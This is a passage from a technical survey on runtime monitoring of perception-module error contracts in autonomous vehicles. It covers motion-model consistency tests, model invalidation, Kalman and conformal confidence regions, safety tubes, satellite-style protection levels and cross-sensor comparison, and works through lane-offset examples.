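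The benefit of testing a sequence depends on how tightly the motion model restricts the state. If the state is a constant speed, every old measurement remains informative. The car's offset can change by up to 0.1 metres per step in either direction, so the range of possible offsets inferred from an output ten steps ago has since widened by a metre on each side.

### Histories that produce the same outputs

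Suppose the car stays at an offset of 1.3 metres and the module reports 0.95 at every step. Each output has an error of 0.35 and violates the contract. The monitor starts with the interval [0.55, 1.05], widens it to [0.45, 1.15], intersects it with the preimage and gets [0.55, 1.05] again. The same thing happens at every step, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

A more sophisticated monitor could not do better with the same information. Consider a second car that stays at 0.8 and whose module also reports 0.95 at every step. Its error is 0.15, which the contract allows. Both cars obey the motion model, start in R and produce identical outputs, so a monitor that receives only the outputs must give both the same verdict. An alarm would be false for the car at 0.8, and silence would miss the violation for the car at 1.3. A longer recording or a larger neural network would not help. A monitor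 that made random decisions would raise the alarm with the same probability in both cases. Knowing that one of the histories is much more common would improve the monitor's guess, but the guess could still be wrong.

The same argument applies to many errors besides a constant offset. If a contract limits the size of the error and the outputs form a path that the vehicle could have followed, they are consistent with a history in which every output was exactly right, so the test cannot raise an alarm. For example, if the car stays in the middle of the lane while the outputs drift to one side by 0.1 metres per step, the error reaches 1.5 metres after 15 steps without an alarm. The test detects errors that change abruptly, such as when the network suddenly confuses one lane marking with another, but it misses slow drift and constant bias.

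Researchers in runtime verification, the checking of a system's behaviour while it runs, treat this as a question of what an observer can know. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses small systems in which an observer sees a signal p at each step but cannot see whether an error has occurred. In one system, a different signal r appears two steps after the error, so the observer learns of it after a fixed delay. In another, p continues forever whether or not the error occurs, so the observer never learns of it. In an intermediate case, r always follows an error eventually, but the wait has no upper limit. An engineer who knows only that a monitor will eventually detect every fault therefore cannot conclude that it will do so in time to prevent an accident.

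### Evidence that separates the histories

A bound that varies with the state can make the test more sensitive in some places than in others. In the lane example, a jump in the output from 0 to 0.65 passes, because a car that moved from 0.3 to 0.4 could have produced both values. A jump of the same size from 0.95 to 1.6 raises an alarm, because the contract allows little error near the edge. With a constant bound of 0.4 metres, that jump would also pass. But a tighter bound near the edge does not expose a constant shift, because the shifted outputs could be the true positions, and zero error satisfies any bound of this form.

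Control inputs also help, because a monitor without the steering commands has to allow for every movement the car could make. With the commands, it can predict the movement more narrowly and compare it with the change in the outputs. Suppose that a module reports only three quarters of the true offset. The car moves from 1.2 metres on the right to 1.2 metres on the left, while the outputs change from 0.9 to −0.9. According to the steering commands, the car moved 2.4 metres, but the outputs moved only 1.8. The output of 0.9 allows offsets from 0.5 to 1.0, so after the manoeuvre the car would have to be between −1.4 and −1.9. The output of −0.9 allows only −0.5 to −1.0. These sets are 0.4 metres apart, so the monitor raises an alarm if the disturbances during the manoeuvre add up to less than that. At 0.1 metres of sideways movement per step, the manoeuvre takes 24 steps, so the prediction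 may be off by no more than about 1.7 centimetres per step for the monitor to raise the alarm.

The same manoeuvre does not reveal a constant shift of 0.35 metres, because the outputs also move by the full 2.4 metres. Movement reveals such a shift only when the outputs reach a fixed limit. If the car moved to 1.3 metres on the left, the module would report −1.65, which is not consistent with any state in R.

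A system can also move specifically to test itself. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* lists this as a separate branch of the field, active fault detection, in which engineers design extra inputs to reveal faults. On a public road, such inputs would have to be safe even if the suspected fault were present.

### Three verdicts

A monitor without access to the true state needs three verdicts, based on the state histories compatible with the evidence so far. The verdict is *violated* if every such history contains a contract violation, *satisfied* if none does, and *undecided* if only some do. Bollig defines verdicts in the same way in terms of knowledge, so that the monitor returns true or false only when the observer knows the answer. "Satisfied" can refer only to the outputs so far, since the next one may violate the contract.

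A monitor's verdict depends on its assumptions, which can settle questions about unobserved events. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the property requires an event *a* within the first 10 time units and no event *b* within the first 20. The monitor cannot observe *b*, but it may assume that *b* never occurs in the first time unit or within 10 units after an *a*. It observes *a* at time 0, again between times 6 and 7, and again between times 15 and 16. Each *a* rules out *b* for the next 10 units, and together these periods cover the first 20. At time 16, the monitor can therefore report that the property holds.

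Cimatti and colleagues add a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for observations that no history allowed by the assumptions could produce. An alarm from the set-membership test means "out-of-model" if the contract is one of the assumptions, but "violated" if the contract is the property to check and the only assumptions are the motion model and the start set.

The verdict "satisfied" is much harder to reach, because a monitor checking the contract must not assume the contract holds when narrowing down the state. Suppose a reliable external measurement places the car between 0.7 and 0.9 metres at the start, and the module then reports 0.95 at every step. The error is initially at most 0.25, and the contract is satisfied. One step later, the car is between 0.6 and 1.0, the error is at most 0.35, and the contract is still satisfied. After another step, the car could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1.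 The contract allows the output if the car is at 0.8 but not if it is at 0.5 or 1.1, so the verdict becomes undecided. It can return to "satisfied" only with new evidence about the state that does not depend on the module.

A monitor that stays silent has therefore usually reached the verdict "undecided", and a display that showed this as "contract satisfied" would be misleading.

### Model invalidation and guaranteed delays

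Control engineers call this test model invalidation. They reject a model if it could not have produced the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harirchi and Ozay, 2016) uses the test to detect faults. Its models switch between modes, each with its own linear equations plus a constant term, and the detector does not observe which mode is active. A solver searches for states, noise, values of the uncertain parameters and a sequence of modes that together satisfy the model's equations and limits. If none exist, the data are inconsistent with the model of the healthy system, and the detector reports a fault.

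Guaranteeing the detection delay also requires a model of the fault. A fault is T-detectable if no sequence of T inputs and outputs is possible under both the healthy and the faulty model. If such a fault persists, a detector that keeps only the latest T samples will raise an alarm within T samples of the fault's onset. It never raises a false alarm as long as the healthy model is correct.

Harirchi and Ozay tested the detector on a simulated building with four rooms, heated by two pumps that send warm water past concrete slabs. The model has six temperatures, sampled every five minutes, and four modes, one for each on/off combination of the pumps. The fault was a valve stuck halfway, which halved the heat transfer from one of the pumps. This fault is hard to notice because the temperatures can stay within their normal range. The analysis showed that it was detectable within T = 8 samples,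 or 40 minutes. This calculation took 36.57 seconds, compared with 10,008 seconds for an earlier method. In the test run, the fault began at sample 51 and the detector found it at sample 53.

The choice of sensors had a large effect. In a separate comparison that included noise, the required window was six samples with all six temperatures and seven with only one slab and two rooms. With all four rooms but neither slab, it was more than 100 samples, or over eight hours. Without noise or uncertainty, two samples would have been enough for the four rooms. (The paper does not explain why the window for all six temperatures is 6 here but 8 in the main analysis.)

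A variant of the fault can be distinguished from normal behavior only under some inputs. The valve can now close fully but open only halfway, so the building behaves normally whenever that pump is off. No value of T works for this fault, because the pump might never run. Harirchi and Ozay therefore introduce a weaker guarantee that applies only if the pump switches on, and with this condition T = 8 is enough again. In their simulation, the detector found nothing during the first 30 samples, when the pump was off, and raised the alarm as soon as the pump came on.

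They suggest that a fault which never produces abnormal data may not matter much in operation. This is plausible for a valve stuck only in positions nobody uses, but not for perception, because the controller acts on the outputs. A car that is 35 centimetres closer to the edge of its lane than its module reports is in danger because the data look normal.

In the lane example, "any violation of the contract" is not T-detectable for any T, because the constant shift produces outputs that a conforming module could also produce. Detection can be guaranteed for narrower classes of fault. For example, two successive outputs more than 0.9 metres apart always trigger the alarm, because the contract allows an error of at most 0.4 metres in each output and the car moves at most 0.1 metres between them.

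### Sampling when the model is a neural network

The solver in Harirchi and Ozay's detector needs the model's equations in a suitable form. *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a computer can run the model and that the model has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that if two sets of model parameters differ by at most r, the outputs differ by at most L·r. Neural networks have such a constant. The unknown parameters can include the vehicle's state.

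ModelGuard draws random parameter values and runs the model with each. If any of them reproduces the recorded data to within a tolerance ε, the data are certainly consistent with the model. If a sample misses the data by a distance d greater than ε, every parameter value closer to it than (d − ε)/L must also miss, so ModelGuard eliminates that neighbourhood. If it stops without finding a match, it reports the data as inconsistent and gives a "confidence", which is a lower limit on the share of the parameter space it has eliminated, not the probability that the verdict is correct. With a confidence of 0.6, up to 40% of the space could still contain a match.

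Carpenter and colleagues tested the program on three systems:

| System | Recordings | Labelled consistent | Typical confidence for the rest | Average time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (simulated) | 40, half with added noise | 20 | above 0.9 | 2.2 microseconds |
| Underwater vehicle (simulated) | 36, half with a damaged fin | 21 | above 0.8 | 4.8 microseconds |
| Small racing car (real LiDAR data) | 88 | 55 | about 0.6 | 10.6 microseconds |

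Of the underwater recordings, 21 were consistent, within the tolerance, with the motion model of an undamaged vehicle. Only 18 of the underwater recordings came from an undamaged vehicle, so at least three of the 21 came from a vehicle with a damaged fin.

The racing-car test checks each scan separately and does not use the car's movement. Its model predicts 21 LiDAR distances from the car's position and heading in a corridor, and the program searches for a position and heading that would explain the scan. This is a preimage test on the raw sensor data. Because some laser rays often fail to return, the test ignores the four largest discrepancies in each scan.

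ModelGuard identified the consistent recordings in less than half a second, but confirming an inconsistency with high confidence took too long for use while driving. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest treating data as suspect if the program does not find an explanation within a short time. They illustrate this with four runs of the racing car, two of which ended in a crash. A hypothetical monitor that raised an alarm when more than two thirds of the past second was inconsistent would have warned of a crash three seconds before it happened. Four runs are too few to estimate how often such a monitor would raise false alarms.

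### Cost and growing sets

The set of possible states is easy to store when it is an interval. When the state includes position, heading and speed, the set's exact shape soon becomes too complicated to store, and a bound that varies with the state can split it into separate pieces. Programs therefore replace it with a simpler shape that contains it, such as a box or an ellipsoid. The enlarged set still contains the true state whenever the exact one does, so this causes no false alarms, but the test can miss a contradiction that would have been found with the exact set.

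In the run with the late alarm, for example, if the program stores one interval instead of two for the preimage of 1.3, that interval includes the gap between 1.0 and 1.2 metres, which the contract excludes. The exact test confines the car to the range from 0.9 to 1.0, because the car cannot cross the gap in one step. The simplified set instead grows through the gap, reaching 1.15, then 1.25, then 1.35. When the output of 1.45 arrives, the simplified set still overlaps the preimage of 1.45, so the program raises no alarm.

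The enlargement can also build up, since each step starts with the excess from the one before. Cong and colleagues note that this wrapping effect can make the gap between the computed set and the exact one grow without limit. Constrained zonotopes, which are many-sided shapes described by a list of line segments and linear equations, reduce the problem for linear systems because they can represent both the prediction and the intersection exactly. But their descriptions get longer at every step, so programs still have to simplify them from time to time. Cong and colleagues propose a filter that keeps the size of the sets bounded and, for systems whose measurements determine the full state over time, needs little more than matrix multiplication.

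Harirchi and Ozay's solver works directly with the equations for all the samples in the window, so it doesn't need to compute the sets. The same approach would work for the lane contract, with a yes-or-no variable at each step for whether the car is in the inner zone. The number of combinations doubles with every step, although solvers can usually rule out most of them early. Without a guaranteed T, the engineer must choose between a problem that grows for as long as the vehicle runs and a fixed window that may miss some faults.

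*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes a monitor that stores information as formulas, which generally become more numerous as the run continues. For true-or-false values and for linear algebra, the paper shows how to condense the formulas so that memory use stays constant and they still support every conclusion that the full record would.

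Mitsch and Platzer do most of the work at the design stage. The condition to check has the form "there is a true state such that ...", and searching for that state during operation would take time. Their software rewrites the condition in advance so that checking it requires only arithmetic on the measurements. The rewritten condition can be much longer. For a model of road traffic control with sensor uncertainty, it grew from 208 operators to 877.

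## Checking the bound over a confidence region for the state

When the motion model is not enough to reach a verdict, statistical methods can narrow down the state further. They produce a confidence region C, a set that contains the true state with a stated probability, such as 95%. The monitor can then evaluate the contract at every state in C.

### The region test

For an output y, let the margin at a state x be H(x) − |y − x|. The contract allows the output in that state if the margin is zero or more. The verdict is *satisfied* if this is the case at every x in C, *violated* if it is the case at none, and *undecided* otherwise. In the lane example, an output of 0.95 gives these verdicts:

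| Region C | Error and bound within C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4 | error 0.25 to 0.45, bound 0.1 everywhere | violated |
| 0.8 to 1.1 | within the bound up to 1.05, above it beyond | undecided |
| 0.7 to 1.04 | within the bound everywhere | satisfied |

In the third row, the largest error is 0.25 (at 0.7) and the smallest bound is 0.1 (beyond 1 metre). A program that compared these two numbers would return "undecided", because they belong to different states. The monitor has to compare the error and the bound at the same x.

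If C contains the true state, a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is correct. A verdict can therefore be wrong only if C misses the true state, which happens at most 5% of the time with a 95% region.

The region C must also be small. Beyond 1 metre, the monitor returns "satisfied" for a perfect output only if C extends no more than 0.1 metres to either side of it. If C is 0.2 metres wide, contains the true state and lies entirely beyond 1 metre, the monitor is guaranteed to detect an error only if it exceeds 0.3 metres. If C contains y, the verdict can never be "violated", because the bound would hold if the true state were y.

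### Regions from a Kalman filter

The most common source of a confidence region is the Kalman filter that many vehicles already run. It keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and a covariance matrix P that describes the uncertainty of this estimate. At each step it predicts the next state and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new output. If the system is linear and all the noise is Gaussian, the 95% region consists of the states for which

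(x − x̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̂) ≤ q

where q is the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the state has components. For a single offset, this is x̂ ± 1.96√P. A particle filter represents the uncertainty by many weighted guesses instead, and C is then a set that holds 95% of the weight.

Nonlinear motion, non-Gaussian noise or a wrong model can make these regions too small or too large, even when the estimate is accurate (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026, *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*).

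The filter computes the confidence region C from the same perception outputs that the contract check is meant to test, which is a more basic problem. In a linear filter, the covariance P depends on the assumed noise levels but not on the outputs, so a bad output moves the region without widening it.

Engineers test a filter using its innovation, the difference between an output and the filter's prediction of it. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) is νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the innovation and S is the filter's predicted covariance for ν. When the output is a single number, such as the offset, the NIS of a correct filter averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

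Suppose that the filter assumes random sideways movement with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres per step and output errors with a standard deviation of 8 centimetres. Its 95% region then settles at about 8.7 centimetres on either side of the estimate, and each output moves the estimate 31% of the way towards itself. The car stays at 1.3 metres and the estimate is also 1.3 when the module begins to report 0.95 at every step:

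| Bad outputs so far | NIS | Estimate | 95% region | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 1.19 | 1.10 to 1.28 | violated |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.12 | 1.03 to 1.20 | undecided |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.06 | 0.98 to 1.15 | undecided |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.90 to 1.07 | undecided |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.87 to 1.05 | satisfied |

The innovation test flags only the first two outputs, because the estimate then moves towards the wrong value. At the ninth output, the region test indicates that the contract holds, although the car is 25 centimetres outside the region. If the error had built up slowly, the two tests might never have raised an alarm.

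Many filters discard outputs with a large innovation, which engineers call gating. With a gate at 3.84, this filter would reject the first 26 bad outputs, and its region would stay centred on 1.3 and widen with each step. The region test would return "violated" for the first 15 bad outputs and "undecided" from the 16th. At the 27th, the filter's uncertainty would be large enough for 0.95 to pass the gate, and the estimate would jump 80% of the way towards it. Gating therefore allows time to respond, but it also makes the filter reject correct outputs if the car really does move abruptly.

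### What innovation tests can establish

The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) measures the true estimation error relative to P, just as the NIS measures the innovation relative to S. Engineers can use it to check directly whether the confidence regions have the right size. But the NEES requires the true state, so they usually compute it in simulation, as *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) describes, and have to use the NIS during operation. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) averages the NIS over the latest K outputs. If the filter's assumptions hold, K times this average follows a chi-square distribution with Km degrees of freedom, where m is the number of values in each output.

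Gating distorts this test as well. According to *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025), the usual comparison with m is not valid for the outputs that pass the gate. If a gate removes the worst 5% of scalar outputs, a perfectly calibrated filter has an average NIS of about 0.76 on the rest. An engineer who expected 1 would conclude that the filter was too cautious, and might shrink its regions. A monitor should also count the rejected outputs, since these are the most likely to violate the bound.

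An innovation test cannot check a part of the state that has no effect on the measurements. Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel (2026) simulated drone tracking with 5G signals in *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*. They found that one transmitter and one receiver leave the drone's elevation unobservable, so the filter needs an assumed height. Over five runs, the final altitude estimates varied by 12.7 metres. Adding either a second transmitter or a two-dimensional antenna array reduced this spread to 0.2 metres. With the second transmitter, the estimate was 55.3 metres for a true altitude of 55 metres. With the antenna array, however, the elevation estimate had a bias of 6 metres, so close agreement between estimates does not show that they are accurate.

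### Conformal regions

Conformal prediction can correct the size of a filter's regions using recorded trajectories with known states. It can bound the perception error directly, but here it calibrates a region for the state. In the simplest of the three methods of Weisman and colleagues, the filter runs on each recorded trajectory, and the score at each step is

(x − x̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̂) − q

which is positive if the true state was outside the filter's region. The method takes a high quantile of these scores and adds it to q. If 95% of the true states had a squared distance of up to 9, for instance, instead of the theoretical 3.84, the region in the lane example would grow from 8.7 to 13.4 centimetres on either side.

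The other two methods train a neural network on the filter's estimate and covariance. One learns the boundaries of a convex region. The other learns a mixture of Gaussian distributions, so its region can have separate pieces, as some preimages of the lane contract do.

The method can guarantee coverage at each time step, or over the whole trajectory if it uses the largest score in each trajectory, as Geng and colleagues do. With the largest score, a 95% guarantee for the whole trajectory needs at least 19 recorded trajectories. Calibrating 50 steps separately and combining them with a union bound needs at least 999.

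These corrections do not solve the problem in the table. Once the filter has followed the bad outputs, the squared distance of the true offset from the estimate is about 60. The corrected region would include the true offset only if more than 5% of the calibration data contained errors that large. In that case the region would extend about 35 centimetres in both directions at every step, so the verdict would always be "undecided" near the edge of the lane.

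Some researchers use conformal regions to choose safe actions without deciding whether the contract holds. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) computes a set of possible states from each observation and restricts the system's actions accordingly. Its case study is aircraft taxiing. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) surrounds the estimated state with a ball of radius r, calibrated on whole trajectories, and takes the smallest safety margin in the ball. Replacing the safety margin with the contract margin in this calculation gives the "satisfied" half of the region test.

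They also handle the time between two samples. If the estimation error grows at a rate of at most L times its size plus w, then after a time Δ the radius has grown to

r·e^(LΔ) + (w/L)(e^(LΔ) − 1).

With r = 10 centimetres, L = 0.5 per second and w = 20 centimetres per second, the region's radius grows to 12.6 centimetres after a tenth of a second. If the contract's bound is 10 centimetres, this growth can change the result of the check.

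### A calibrated lower bound on the margin

The monitor may not need a region for the whole state if it uses only one number, the contract margin. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) compute calibrated lower bounds on such numbers from recent images. They train a neural network to predict quantities such as the clearance in front of a vehicle. On separate calibration runs, they measure how much the network overestimates each quantity, and during operation they subtract a high quantile of these overestimates from the network's prediction. If the result is positive, the monitor certifies the condition.

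The experiments used simulated pedestrian crossings and 8.8-second Waymo driving scenarios, drawn as small overhead images. All bounds had a permitted failure rate of 10%. A bound can be valid at one randomly chosen moment of a run or throughout the run, and the second guarantee makes the monitor much more conservative. In the Waymo scenarios, the clearance in front of the car had always been sufficient over the latest five time steps. One version of the monitor certified this 96.9% of the time with the random-moment guarantee, but only 64.1% with the whole-run guarantee.

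Engineers could apply the method to a perception contract by recording the true margin H(x) − |y − x| in calibration runs, training a network to predict it from the images and the output y, and subtracting a quantile of the network's overestimates from its prediction. The result is a valid lower bound on the margin as long as the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable (their order carries no information). Whenever this bound is zero or more, the monitor would report that the contract holds.

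However, such a guarantee can hold even if the monitor detects no violations. Suppose that 5% of runs contain a violation and the permitted failure rate is 10%. A network that predicts a margin of zero for every image overestimates the margin in only 5% of runs, so the calibration subtracts nothing. The monitor then certifies every output, including every violation, and the guarantee still holds.

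A milder form of this appears in the Waymo results. One safety condition held 96% of the time. With the random-moment guarantee, the monitor certified it 85.0% of the time, and 98.5% of the certificates were correct. But the monitor certified the condition at 31.9% of the moments when it was false. With the whole-run guarantee, the monitor made no such errors in the test, but it certified only 52.0% of moments.

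To do better than the empty monitor, the network has to predict the perception error itself. If it can do this from the images, engineers could subtract the predicted error from the module's output to improve the estimate. The remaining errors would be those the network cannot predict, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

### The tube from the safety proof

A safety proof often computes where the vehicle can be at each moment, and the monitor can use this set as C. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, compute such sets, called tubes, around a planned path. Let d_c be the distance between the planned and the true state, and d_e the distance between the true and the estimated state, both measured in a way chosen for the proof. In simplified form, their bounds are

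rate of change of d_e ≤ −λ_e d_e + a + b·ε

rate of change of d_c ≤ −λ_c d_c + L·d_e + c

where ε is the bound on the perception error, λ_e and λ_c describe how strongly the estimator and the controller correct deviations, L describes how much a wrong estimate disturbs the controller, and a, b and c account for noise and the sizes involved. In the long run, d_e is at most (a + bε)/λ_e. A larger perception error therefore widens the tube for the estimate, which in turn widens the tube for the vehicle.

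The planner computes the tube in advance, so a wrong value from the module does not move it, as it would the Kalman region. But the tube contains the vehicle only if the perception errors so far have stayed within their bound. The monitor can establish this by induction, as in the safety proof. If the first output is within the contract for every state in the tube, the vehicle is still in the tube at the next step, and the same argument applies to the next output. Each verdict is proven as long as every verdict is "satisfied" and the start state and motion model are as assumed.

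After the first "undecided" verdict, the tube may no longer contain the car, so later "satisfied" verdicts are not guaranteed to be correct. Suppose the tube runs from 0.65 to 0.95 metres. Outputs between 0.55 and 1.05 satisfy the lane contract everywhere in the tube. An output of 1.1 would be within the bound if the car were at 0.95 but not if it were at 0.65. If that output violated the contract, the controller may have steered the car out of the tube, and a later output of 0.95 could be judged "satisfied" with the car at 1.3. A later "violated" verdict still proves that some output has broken the contract, although it may have been an earlier one.

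For the chain to continue, the module has to be much more accurate than its contract requires. With this tube and a bound of 0.4 metres, the verdict is certain to be "satisfied" only if the error is at most 0.1 metres. Near the edge of the lane, where the bound is 0.1 metres, the check could never return that verdict with a tube of the same width.

Chou and colleagues estimate their perception bound from data, so it holds only with high probability and only in a trusted domain near the training data. Their planner therefore keeps the whole tube inside this domain. In 150 simulated trials with a car and 150 with a drone, the vehicle and its state estimate always stayed in their tubes. Without this restriction, the car left its tube in 90 trials and the drone in 61. In some of these trials, the vehicle entered positions absent from the training data, the perception error rose sharply, and the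 vehicle crashed.

### Protection levels

Satellite navigation has long had a way to bound a position error without knowing the true position. A receiver usually picks up more satellites than it needs. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) finds the position that best fits all the signals and measures the remaining disagreement, called the residual. A large residual indicates a fault. When the residual is small, RAIM computes a protection level, a bound on the position error that also allows for a fault the residual test has missed.

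Aviation rules compare the protection level with an alert limit ℓ, the largest error that is safe for the operation. If the protection level is above ℓ, the system counts as unavailable and the crew must rely on other instruments. The integrity risk is the probability of the dangerous case,

P(error > ℓ and the residual test passes)

and the protection level is the smallest ℓ that keeps this probability within a fixed budget.

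*Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (Li and Waslander, 2019) applies the idea to drones that locate themselves by camera, and reports that its protection level is significantly more reliable than the common three-standard-deviation bound. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies the residual test to aircraft landing. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in an image and gives an uncertainty for each. A program then computes the aircraft pose that best fits these corners, calculates where the corners should appear from that pose, and compares the calculated positions with the network's.

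In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No pose fits both the correct and the misplaced corners of a runway of known length, so the residual is large. The researchers simulated the same mistake in all 1,261 validation images, and the faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. However, the test gets weaker as the corner errors become more similar. If all the corners shift together in a way that another pose would explain, the residual is zero and the test cannot detect the fault.

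Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, added the protection level. For each coordinate j of the pose, it is

PLⱼ = λ · max gⱼ + k · σⱼ

The first term covers a missed fault. For each corner that might be wrong, gⱼ is the largest shift in the estimate that a fault there can cause per unit of residual, and the formula uses the worst corner. λ is the residual size at which the test misses a fault with the permitted probability. The second term covers ordinary noise, where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the estimate and k depends on the risk budget. In the paper's main example, with a risk budget of 1 in 100,000, k is about 4.6, λ is about 7 and the permitted probability of a miss is about 1.2%.

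The resulting bounds are wide. For a simulated camera 1 kilometre from the runway, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel in the positions of the four runway corners, the protection level along the approach path was more than 400 metres. With 30 marked points instead of four, it was under 26 metres. At 2 kilometres with four corners, it was over 700 metres along the path and 24 to 52 metres sideways and in height, while the runway was only 50 metres wide. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, these figures fell to under 140 metres along the path, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres in height.

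A protection level gives a region centred on the estimate, so the region test can return only "satisfied" or "undecided", and only the residual test can reveal a fault. In the lane example, an output of 0.95 with a protection level of 0.08 satisfies the contract, while a protection level of 0.2 leaves it undecided. A state-dependent bound works like an alert limit that varies with position, so the monitor has to check it at every position in the region.

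Unlike the Kalman region, this method explicitly allows for errors that its own test misses. The allowance depends on how often faults occur. Historical records exist for satellite faults, but not for faults in neural networks that find runway corners. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The test can cover only one corner failure at a time, because the four corners give eight pixel coordinates and there are six unknowns. At the assumed rate, two corners fail together in about 6 of every 100 million images, far below the risk budget. At a rate of 1.3 in 1,000 per corner, double failures alone would use up the budget. The independence assumption is even more fragile, because misidentifying one edge of the runway affects two corners at once. If this happened in 1 image out of 10,000, the unmonitored risk would be ten times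 the budget.

### Rare violations and average coverage

A 95% confidence region misses the true state in up to 5% of cases. Suppose 0.1% of outputs violate the contract. Then 100,000 outputs include 100 violations and up to 5,000 misses. A miss causes a false alarm if the output would violate the contract at every state in the region. If one miss in five does this, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 9% of the monitor's alarms are correct even if it detects all 100 violations. If every miss caused a false alarm, the figure would be 2%.

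The share of false alarms is likely to be highest where the bound is tightest. When the contract allows an error of 0.4 metres, a region that narrowly misses the true state will usually still contain states in which the output is allowed. With a bound of 0.1 metres, a narrow miss can leave the region with no such states.

The same arithmetic also weakens the verdict "satisfied". All 100 violations could be among the 5,000 misses, in which case the region would be wrong at every violation and still have 95% coverage. This is a realistic possibility when the region is computed from the module's outputs, because the violation itself pulls the region away from the true state. Jahanshahi and Chen state this limitation of their own method, whose guarantee is an average over runs and does not hold for a particular state or trajectory.

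Engineers could demand much higher coverage. For at least 90% of alarms to be correct in the worst case, assuming the monitor detects every violation, the region can miss the true state in only about 0.011% of cases. For a Gaussian error, this makes the region about twice as wide as at 95% coverage, so the monitor leaves more verdicts undecided. A conformal region at this level needs at least 9,000 recorded trajectories.

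They could also calibrate the region only on trajectories that contain a violation, which would guarantee the coverage where it is most needed. For 95% coverage, this takes at least 19 such trajectories. If one trajectory in 1,000 contains a violation, collecting them takes about 19,000 recordings. More directly, they could run the finished monitor on recordings with known states and count its correct alarms and missed violations. This requires no assumptions about the region, but it also needs a lot of data when violations are rare.

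### Conditions that differ from calibration

A conformal region, like the uncertainty estimates that Lawal and colleagues tested, can lose much of its coverage when a new run differs from the calibration runs, for example because of fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar road. Perception errors are also likely to grow in these conditions, so the region may become unreliable at the same time as the perception module it is supposed to check.

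The monitor can change which states the vehicle reaches, because the vehicle may slow down or change its path after an alarm. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore require calibration runs from the same closed loop used in operation. Engineers who add a monitor to an existing vehicle would have to record new runs with the monitor switched on.

In other applications, conformal methods can adapt to such changes. A program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand receives the true value a day later, and can widen its intervals if too many were wrong. Weisman and colleagues point out that this is generally impossible when tracking a state, because the true state remains unknown even after the estimate is made. Coverage could fall from 95% to 50% during a drive without changing how the regions look.

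## Using other sensors and modules as indirect evidence

If a car stays 1.3 metres from the lane centre while its camera module reports 0.95, the reports can pass the motion-model test at every step and, after a few steps, the region test too. A second sensor that measures the offset in another way can expose this error, because its output will differ from the camera's. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists comparison with additional sensors as an indirect way to find perception errors when the truth is unavailable. It also lists checking against physical laws, checking consistency over time and monitoring the activity inside the neural network.

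### What a disagreement proves

Suppose the camera module reports y₁ and a LiDAR module reports y₂ for the same true offset x. Their errors are e₁ = y₁ − x and e₂ = y₂ − x. The true offset cancels in the difference,

y₁ − y₂ = e₁ − e₂

so a monitor can compute this difference without knowing x. If the outputs differ by d, the triangle inequality gives

|e₁| + |e₂| ≥ d.

Let H₁(x) and H₂(x) be the largest errors allowed for the two modules in state x. If the distance d between their estimates is larger than H₁(x) + H₂(x), at least one module has exceeded its bound, but this doesn't identify which one.

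Agreement between the modules is much weaker evidence, because both can make the same error. If both report an offset 0.35 metres too small, their disagreement d is zero. A small d limits the camera's error e₁ only if engineers have a separate reason to trust the LiDAR's error bound H₂(x), in which case |e₁| ≤ d + H₂(x). For example, if the LiDAR is known to be accurate to 0.1 metres and the modules disagree by 0.05 metres, the camera's error is at most 0.15 metres.

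Correlated errors can also make both sensors look more accurate than they are. If both errors have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, their difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). For σ = 20 centimetres and ρ = 0.9, that is about 9 centimetres. An engineer who saw this spread and assumed independent errors would estimate σ at about 6 centimetres.

### A threshold that is valid in every state

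The sum H₁(x) + H₂(x) depends on the unknown state. To avoid false alarms, the monitor has to use the largest sum over the set X of all states the vehicle could be in:

T = max over x in X of [H₁(x) + H₂(x)]

In the lane example, the camera's bound is 0.4 metres in the inner zone and 0.1 in the outer one. If the LiDAR's bound is 0.1 everywhere, the threshold T is 0.5. Suppose the car is at 1.3, the camera outputs 0.95 and the LiDAR outputs 1.3. The outputs differ by 0.35, so the monitor raises no alarm, even though the two bounds at the car's actual position add up to only 0.2. Since the LiDAR could be wrong by 0.1 in the same direction as the camera, an alarm is certain only if the camera's error exceeds 0.6 metres, which is six times the contract's bound there.

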